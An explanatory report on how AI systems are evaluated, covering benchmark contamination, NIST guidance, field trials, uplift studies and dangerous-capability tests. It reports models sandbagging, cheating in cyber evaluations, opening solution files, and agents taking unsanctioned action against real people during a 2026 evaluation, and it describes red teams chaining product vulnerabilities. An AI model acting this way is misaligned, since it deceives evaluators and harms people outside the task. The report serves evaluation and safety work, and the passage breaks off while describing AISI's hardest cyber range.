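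Published benchmarks are especially vulnerable to contamination because people copy them across the web. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), NIST recommends precautions such as including a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in the test files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably been exposed to the file. Failure to reproduce it is weaker evidence that the test is clean, since someone may have copied the questions without the string.

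Models can also find answers during a test. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST considers the decision to allow internet access particularly important for this reason. The international network advises evaluators to turn off internet access unless the test requires it, and to search the records for signs of cheating, such as a model opening a solution file left in the test environment.

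A more ordinary problem is improving a system with the same questions later used to test it. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting a model to perform at its best. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final test. If the insurer has 1,000 customer messages, it could give the vendor 800 for tuning and withhold the other 200 for the final test.

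Governments have also begun to build withheld tests. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISSI, NIST's centre for testing advanced AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the benchmark has 600 questions and that the best models answered about 67% correctly. Max Fenkell of Scale said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so it was essential to use questions they had never seen. Scale has an interest in selling new tests, but the contamination example supports his argument.

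NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), launched in July 2026, applies this idea to many fields. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to test in a closed environment. Model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data, and data providers learn how leading models perform on their task without running the test themselves. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

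The programme started with three tests and results from one model. MeriTalk reports that the first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that handle both images and text. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but the timing of its four phases depends on capacity and demand. An insurer could offer a dataset of customer questions, although in the early phases NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add.

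NIST warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* FAQ against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Withholding the test questions prevents one kind of error, but a good genomics score is still almost no evidence of how well a model would handle flood cover for an insurer. Withholding the questions also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. And a developer that can submit 20 versions of a model and advertise the best result will benefit from luck even if it never sees a question.

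### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

NIST collects many of these precautions in AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models. The practices are voluntary and are listed in the order of the steps in an evaluation.

Evaluators first define what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They then choose benchmarks and document whether each one measures the ability directly or by proxy. Smith reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

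Next, evaluators design the test procedure, run the test, track the results and look for bugs. NIST wants the procedure to allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and limit costs. DCOD gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), so that a system can't win just by using more computing power. Evaluators should also record settings such as temperature and how much reasoning the model did before answering.

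Finally, evaluators analyse the results, report the uncertainty as a confidence interval or standard error, share details and data, and qualify their claims. The insurer would report 92% accuracy with an interval of 88% to 96%, along with the product version and how the questions were drawn.

The Princeton researchers support the structure but object that NIST's draft treats repeated runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They say evaluators cannot measure consistency without repeated runs. They also want reports to cover the worst outcomes, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and an unauthorised purchase as one failure each. Repeated runs cost money, so a small firm could reasonably reserve them for questions where a wrong answer does serious harm.

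AI 800-2 does not appear to be final as of early December 2026. NIST closed the comment period on 31 March, and the international network still linked to the initial draft in July. In November, NIST invited comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about evaluating how much AI improves what people can do. A buyer that cites AI 800-2 in a contract should specify the January 2026 draft, since NIST may change the practices.

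### Results question by question

In the draft, NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test question as well as totals. This takes little extra work once the test is done, and it lets readers find out things they can't tell from the totals.

Suppose a buyer is comparing two assistants, and A gets 184 of the 200 questions right while B gets 176. If B fails the 16 questions that A fails and eight others, A did better on eight questions and worse on none, which would be unlikely if they were equally good. But if the two fail entirely different questions, A did better on 24 and worse on 16, which could easily be chance. The totals are the same in both cases, so a buyer who sees only 92% and 88% cannot tell whether A is really better.

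Readers can also recalculate the score for their own circumstances. Half of the insurer's customers ask about exclusions and disputes, so it could give those questions more weight. If it knows which questions concern the same document, it can adjust the interval to account for that grouping. Other researchers can look for faulty questions, such as those that the strongest models get wrong and weaker ones get right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues more broadly that average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds or where it fails.

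The Princeton researchers used an AI model to check agents' full transcripts from τ-bench against rules such as verifying a customer's identity. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which nobody could have discovered from the final scores. NIST lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and the researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of agents.

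An evaluator can publish a result for each question without its wording, identifying the question only by a number, a topic and a group. Withholding the wording avoids contaminating the test, which is the main objection to publishing the questions. It also avoids exposing customers' personal data, which transcripts of real conversations may contain. The evaluator can show the full questions to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and publish them once it has stopped using them.

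The insurer could ask the vendor for a spreadsheet with one row per answer, listing the question number, topic, policy document, product version, run and mark. It could then calculate the 68% score on exclusions and disputes itself. It would also see that the score comes from only 100 questions, so the true figure could be from about 59% to 77%.

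## Does a test result hold in actual use?

A spreadsheet of 1,000 marked answers shows the insurer how the vendor's assistant did in the vendor's test, but conditions can differ greatly in actual use. Under MEASURE 2.3, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those in which they will use the system.

Users are the most obvious difference between the test and actual use, because a customer whose kitchen has just flooded writes worse questions than a tester at a desk. Customers also attach blurred photographs and paste in letters from other insurers. The assistant may have been tested with a tidy folder of policy documents, while in use it has to find the right one in a database that still contains last year's. A safeguard added before launch may block every message that mentions death, including most questions about life insurance. Customers have an incentive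 that testers lack, because they can gain from persuading the assistant to confirm cover that the policy excludes. The developer may also replace the underlying model after the test.

Some of these differences help the assistant. A customer who gets a confusing answer can ask again, which a fixed test doesn't allow. The insurer therefore can't simply subtract a few points from the test score to be safe.

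### What people did with chatbots' medical advice

A medical trial shows how much users can matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

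The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

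Part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while a model answering alone could name more. The comparison between people with and without a model doesn't have this problem, and it showed no benefit from the models.

The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out symptoms. The user's first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Only about a third of the models' suggestions were correct, and users were bad at picking out the correct ones. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark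 room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted this. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Models sometimes scored above 80% on the questions where people using them scored below 20% in the trial. The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

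The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots, which may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also not ill, and each earned £2.25. Still, a developer who claims a newer chatbot helps patients needs to test it with people, because a higher exam score wouldn't have shown that in 2024 either.

### From replaying old cases to a randomised trial

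The cheapest realistic check is to replay past cases. The insurer runs last year's messages through the assistant and compares its replies with those the staff wrote. The main expense is marking the replies, and no customer is at risk. But the staff may have been wrong, and the insurer can't replay a conversation past the customer's first message, because the second responded to the staff's reply rather than the assistant's.

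Next, the insurer can run the assistant silently, having it draft an answer to every new message while staff reply as usual without seeing the draft. This test uses current questions and the live database, so it can expose an outdated document that the replay missed. It takes some weeks, and the insurer must connect the assistant to its systems before deciding whether to buy it. The test can't show what customers would do with the answers, which is where the models in the Oxford trial failed.

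An insurer can check whether an AI assistant's test results hold in actual use by running a pilot with a few hundred customers. Pilots tend to look good, though, because managers choose keen staff and easy cases, and everyone watches closely. Without a comparison group, the insurer also can't tell whether complaints fell because of the assistant or because fewer pipes burst in a mild winter.

A randomised trial solves that problem by assigning the assistant to customers at random. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, tells evaluators to consider experiments first, since it is easy to control who can use a digital product and when. Evaluators can randomise who gets access, or they can randomise when people get it, so that everyone has the product eventually. If everyone already has it, they can randomly choose some people to receive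 training or encouragement to use it. Researchers use the same comparison of people with and without AI to study dangerous abilities.

Trials are expensive when the outcome is rare. If six in 1,000 conversations now lead to a complaint and the insurer hopes to cut that to four, it needs about 19,500 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the average may not reveal harm to a minority, such as customers writing in a second language. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* separates the decision to measure outcomes such as literacy or infant mortality from checking that a product behaves as intended. An insurer could likewise skip the trial for questions about office addresses but pay for one on disputed claims.

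Where randomising is impossible, the UK guidance suggests staggering the launch. The insurer could introduce the assistant in some branches first and compare how complaints change in those branches and in the rest. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since the branches that go first may differ in ways that affect complaints. With any of these designs, the insurer has to record how its staff perform before it introduces the assistant, because it can't reconstruct that baseline afterwards.

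Monitoring after launch covers every customer and can catch failures too rare for any trial to find. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, describes such evidence as very large, relatively cheap and broad, but often hard to interpret because of selection. For example, customers with difficult claims may phone instead, which would make the assistant look better than it is. Customers who believe a wrong answer also won't complain, at least until they make a claim.

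### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST combined scripted tests with human testers in the pilot of its ARIA programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025; published as NIST AI 700-2). The report describes three scenarios that stand in for more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect people's dietary needs, which represented the risks of personalisation. In Pathfinder, it had to plan trips, which stood in for cases where AI confidently states something false.

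Each scenario had three levels of testing:

- In model testing, NIST ran a fixed list of prompts. One asked for a hamburger recipe for someone with coeliac disease, and the next asked whether the recipe shouldn't include cheese.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting Pathfinder to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu.
- In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary purposes, such as planning a trip of their own.

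An application also broke the rules if it withheld information it was allowed to give, so one that refused every request would have failed.

Seven annotators then made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. They judged whether the application had broken a rule and whether its answers were current, natural and free of padding. In the uncalibrated data, 111 of their 741 answers to the question about broken rules were "unable to determine." In questionnaires, field testers rated how helpful and accurate the application was, and red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked.

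Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how these answers became a score called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. They converted everything to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk, and combined the results in stages. For one meal planner, the annotators' five marks in model testing (9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95) averaged 6.30. The red-teaming and field-testing scores were each the average of an annotators' score and a testers' score. The overall score was the highest of the three levels. The published examples cover three applications:

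| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Pathfinder and TV Spoilers did worse with people than with scripted prompts, and Meal Planner did better. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that Meal Planner may have done better because users missed faults that annotators noticed, because the model handled single automated prompts badly, or because the prompts were unlike real use. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations, but a customer with an allergy would be much worse off if users were missing faults than if the prompts were unrealistic.

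Taking the highest score is cautious, because good results at one level can't offset bad ones at another. But it also means the noisiest level can determine the final score. Meal Planner's high scores came from small samples, and averaging the three levels would have given it 4.16 instead of 6.30.

The pilot used 51 red teamers and only 19 field testers, and its scores have no margins of error. NIST warns against comparing the applications, since each had a different task. The scores for superfluous information were also oddly uniform across the three applications, at 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing and 4.69 in red teaming. Because the applications are so different, these scores may reflect the question or the annotators more than the applications.

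Greenberg and colleagues list formal validation of CoRIx as future work, so on the stronger reading of NIST's line about capability claims, NIST's own instrument does not yet count as an empirically validated method. A buyer can already copy the practice of testing the same product at all three levels and investigating where the results disagree. NIST published a planning manual for this kind of evaluation in September 2026.

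### Planning a set of tests

Unlike ARIA, which came with set scenarios, the draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026 is for organisations that have to choose their own. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". According to NIST, an organisation tests a system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure.

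The insurer might start from the objective that customers should understand what their policy covers. It could then define two blocks, the accuracy of the answers and customers' understanding of them. Its events would be a replay of old messages and a pilot, and its tools would be a grading guide and a short customer quiz. The replay might show 92% accuracy, while only 70% of pilot customers could say afterwards whether they were covered. A single combined score of 81% would hide this gap, which the insurer would have to explain in the last stage.

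Marks, a risk consultant, expects companies to be tempted to turn the framework into another checklist. He would ask what an evaluation was meant to find out, why the organisation chose its measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what nobody tested. Without those answers, a buyer can't learn much from a vendor's statement that it has "done a TEVV-Athlon".

### Software developers with and without AI

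By early 2025, leading models did well on coding benchmarks, and many people assumed that the models made programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this assumption at METR with 16 experienced developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

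The developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The trial was small and the 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is a good reason not to accept staff estimates of time saved as evidence.

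METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though lower pay may also have been a reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. If AI halves the time a developer needs for five of her ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five, but she submits only those other five, the trial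 will find no effect.

Randomising protects a trial only if participants accept their random assignments. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. An insurer can solve the problem more easily by running its trial before staff come to depend on the product.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried a cheaper method, using an AI model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts would have taken without AI. For seven of METR's technical staff, the estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time they had spent. The paper treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. One likely reason is that people give AI the tasks it does best, including some they would otherwise not have done.

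More recent evidence shows that AI coding ability holds up in real work. Epoch AI, a research group, studied the code that contributors added to OpenAI's public Codex project. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer an estimated 24 hours or more without AI. AI models made these estimates too, but the project had accepted the code.

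Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. Neither analysis has a control group, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but there is much less doubt that models can write code that working engineers accept.

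### When a result expires

METR measured the slowdown with early-2025 tools, and within a year it thought developers were likely getting more of a speed-up. The insurer's results can go out of date just as quickly, and the insurer may not notice if the vendor changes the model without telling it. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice of model changes.

A new model can also do harm even if its total score improves. Suppose the old version answered 184 of the insurer's 200 questions correctly and the new one answers 186 correctly. The new version may have corrected 12 of the old one's mistakes and made ten new ones. If all ten are about flood cover, the insurer should not accept the update.

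How much to retest depends on what has changed. The table gives a reasonable minimum for the insurer.

| What has changed | What to do before relying on the old result |
|---|---|
| The underlying model | Replay the old questions, compare the answers one by one, and run the new version silently for a short time |
| Instructions, tools or safeguards | Replay the topics affected, and test whole tasks if the assistant can take actions |
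| Users, such as brokers instead of customers | Run a small pilot with the new users |
| Subject, such as travel insurance instead of home insurance | Treat it as a new claim, with new questions and a new check of the grader |
| Policies or the law | Correct the answer key first, then replay |
| Nothing known, but live accuracy has fallen | Find the cause, and restrict the assistant in the meantime if the errors are serious |

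The last row requires a threshold. The insurer could check 200 live answers a month and investigate if fewer than 176 are correct. If true accuracy were still 92%, the insurer would get a false alarm only about once every four or five years. If accuracy fell to 88%, the insurer would notice after about two months on average. Rare topics such as flood cover need their own samples, because even a collapse in accuracy on one of them might hardly affect overall accuracy.

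The UK guidance recommends quick checks of immediate effects during launch and after changes, and regular evaluations of longer-term effects once the product is fully in use. This work will stop after the first few months unless someone is responsible for it.

### Testing AI for US government agencies

Government agencies have the same problem and fewer suitable tests to start from. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. It required a benchmark to be realistic and specific to the public sector, examine the process as well as the result, and report measures that matter to government. No benchmark met all these criteria. An AI model helped sort the papers, so some individual judgements may be wrong.

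In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the US government, agreed to work with NIST's centre for testing advanced AI, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that CAISI will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models "within real federal workflows". The work supports USAi, a platform where agencies can try different models. GSA and CAISI also plan guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

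MEASURE 2.3 calls for testing in real workflows, but a result from one agency may not transfer to another. A model that summarises procurement documents well might misread a disability claim. GSA did not tell FedScoop how it currently evaluates models or whether it will publish the results. If it does not publish them, each agency may have to repeat the others' work. On 11 November 2026, Stanford HAI published a blueprint by Sutton, Lummis and Ho for how agencies can evaluate AI tools in high-stakes public services.

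None of this helps a buyer whose contract forbids testing. Ho and Martin describe a law school that had its own AI governance experts but licensed a platform on terms prohibiting any "test or review" of it. GSA's draft contract clause for AI systems would give the government a right to evaluate them. The insurer should ask for the same right before it signs, including permission to test each new version.

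## How can a developer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

A developer that says its model cannot help someone build a weapon or break into a company's network has to rely on tests that the model failed. A model may fail a weak test even if it has the ability, so how much a failure proves depends on how likely the test was to reveal that ability.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, and the model then fails a test of it. If the test would reveal the ability only 40% of the time when it exists, the evaluator should still put the chance at about 38%. If the test would reveal it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. The failure looks the same in both cases, so a developer that reports only the failure leaves out the most important number, which is how often the test would reveal the ability if the model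 had it.

That number depends largely on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. It is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of the abilities that testers missed. One approach is an "auditing game", in which one team prepares models that deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", and another team tries to identify them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used such a game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

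AISI has also published a template for "inability" arguments, which form part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting). A developer making such an argument might list the ways a model could cause a given harm, find a step that all of them require, and show that the model cannot do that step even with strong elicitation. The strength of the argument depends on how complete the list is. For example, if an attacker could avoid the step by hiring a chemist, the model's failure at it provides little assurance of safety.

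### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Under NIST's AI RMF, development and deployment should stop safely when catastrophic risks are present, until someone can manage them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), the Berkeley profile described earlier, builds on this rule. It tells developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities, and track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet.

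The largest developers have written their own frameworks, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

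Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to show when a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests. These thresholds account for improvement between tests, but the company has to guess how fast the model will improve.

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to holding back a model that crossed a threshold until the matching safeguards were ready. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies more on regular public risk reports. Anthropic cited inconclusive evidence as one reason for the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could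 no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because stronger models had come out by the time it ended.

Developers can avoid some of the difficulty of showing that a capability is absent by acting when they cannot rule it out. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, and that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* then reported that the company had placed a model in that category for the first time.

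Under such a rule, weak evidence leads to more protection. A developer that tests poorly should be unable to rule out much, and would have to pay for safeguards it may not need. But in practice the developer also decides when it has ruled out a capability, and phrases such as "many hardened systems" give it wide discretion.

### What the EU asks of model evaluations

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet this duty. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

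The Code's safety and security chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It sets three main requirements for evaluating them.

- Rigour. Evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer whose model failed because of a broken tool would not have met this standard, since the failure had another cause.
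- Elicitation. Evaluators must minimise the risk of missing abilities, including through deception by the model, and must at least match the effort that realistic attackers could make. If criminals can afford to connect a model to hacking tools and run it for a week, a one-hour test without tools is not enough.
- Independence. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model as well. There are exceptions if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the provider has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

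Signatories define risk tiers in advance and leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, later improvements to the model and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Past accuracy deserves more attention than it usually gets, because forecasts of AI's cyber abilities have repeatedly been too low.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For large providers, the maximum fine is the same as under the high-risk rules. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

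Like NIST, the EU does not specify how much evidence is enough. A provider that has not signed the Code can show compliance in other ways, but the Commission can run its own tests to check the result.

### Question sets

The cheapest test is to ask the model questions about a dangerous subject. If it doesn't know the basics, it probably can't guide a novice through the advanced steps, and the developer may not need more expensive tests. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because knowing the facts is only part of carrying out an attack.

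DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, consists of questions whose purpose is ambiguous because the same process might make a useful material or a harmful one. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time, according to FedScoop.

Models' judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern.

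Scale wanted to learn how much a novice would gain from using a model. Questions that models answer alone can't measure this directly, since a novice may misunderstand a correct answer or fail to notice a wrong one. The results can also reflect a model's willingness to answer rather than its ability. If a model refuses to answer 40 questions, the developer learns something about its safeguards but can't tell whether it knows the answers. Someone who got past the safeguards or stole the model could get any answers the model knows.

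Single-question tests also miss what happens over a longer conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic criticised tests that use single prompts and count refusals. A model may respond safely at first but give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context.

### Realistic tasks

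Testers can test the claim more directly by giving the model the task itself, or a harmless version of it, with the tools and time an attacker would have. This is fairly easy for cyberattacks, which can be run safely on a simulated network that behaves much like a real one, but biological weapons have no comparable substitute.

The time and computing power that testers allow can determine the result. AISI found that raising the usual compute limits changed the measured capability, the difficulty of tasks that agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress. In February 2026, it estimated progress in cyber tasks using a limit of 2.5 million tokens. When GPT-6.2 Astra later attacked AISI's hardest simulated network, its median run took 73.1 million tokens. Under the February limit, that run would have stopped after using about 3% of its tokens and been recorded as a failure.

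Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. An attacker can often try again, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success, not the average success rate. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts will almost always succeed at least once in ten attempts.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, shows the value and limits of harder tasks. Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, Elite.

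The result shows that GPT-6 Astra did not solve those particular Elite challenges with the time and tools it had, which is not enough to conclude that it lacks Elite-level ability. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are at best a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. To claim more, a developer would have to show that extra effort made no difference, for example by doubling the computing budget several times and finding no improvement.

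Realistic tests can also overstate a model's ability. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The tests can cause harm too. AISI disclosed in an incident report that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026. Cutting off internet access reduces that danger but removes a resource that real attackers would have.

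### Expert red teams

A fixed task tests only what its designer thought of. Experts can follow up on a near miss, combine partial successes and try another approach when one fails. So their judgment is most useful when a developer would otherwise treat a failed attempt as final.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from product security. A team at CAISI (now CAISSI) found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it combined the flaws with a different kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. If the team had stopped after its first assessment, it would have reported that the product resisted the attack.

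This case was about a product's defences, but the same thing can happen when experts look for a model's abilities. It is hard to know when they should stop looking. If they find nothing, the result is stronger evidence when the developer gave them a version of the model without safeguards and agreed beforehand how long they would search. The results are still hard to reproduce, because another team might have had a better idea.

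### Uplift studies

Many of the most serious claims are about what people can do with a model's help. For example, a developer may want to claim that its model doesn't make a novice meaningfully more capable of making a weapon than they would be without it. The most direct evidence is an uplift study, an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without an AI system.

Researchers choose participants who resemble the people they are worried about and randomly assign them to work with the model or with ordinary resources, usually the internet. The control group matters because much dangerous information is already public, and researchers should not attribute to the model what participants could have found with a search engine. The researchers also need a safe outcome to measure in place of the dangerous one, and graders who don't know which participants used the model.

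Active Site, a research organisation, ran a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. It assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet only, and set them five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference could easily have arisen by chance.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. The results are compatible with anything from AI lowering the completion rate by about nine percentage points to AI raising it by about six, which would nearly double it. With groups of this size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate to about 22%. They would have needed about 320 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling.

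Participants with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for instance, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. These results suggest that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, though they may have helped a little.

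The conclusion can depend on which outcome a study measures. In a separate study by Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, novices who used AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those who did not. This is compatible with the laboratory trial's result, because knowing the right procedure does not give someone steady hands or sterile equipment. A developer might therefore miss a large gain in planning if it ran only the laboratory trial, or overstate what a novice could make if it ran only the computer test.

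Uplift studies are also slow. If a trial takes six months to plan, run and analyse, the developer may have replaced the tested models by the time the results are ready. A finding of substantial uplift is still useful then, because newer models are likely to help at least as much, but a finding of no uplift does not show that the next model will also provide none.

There is no official standard for showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. NIST issued a draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, in November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

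An uplift study gives the strongest evidence about how much a model helps people, but it would not detect whether the model can do the whole task alone. A realistic task with strong elicitation is a more direct test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

### The test on AISI's hardest network

AISI ran such a test on two OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that experts build for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range, Zero Energy, as AISI's hardest to date. It had stronger security than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no planted series of weaknesses leading to the goal, so in principle it might have been impossible to solve.

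The range represented a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI gave each model a computer connected to the network and told it to take control of the research part, without providing passwords or hints. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and gave them no internet access.

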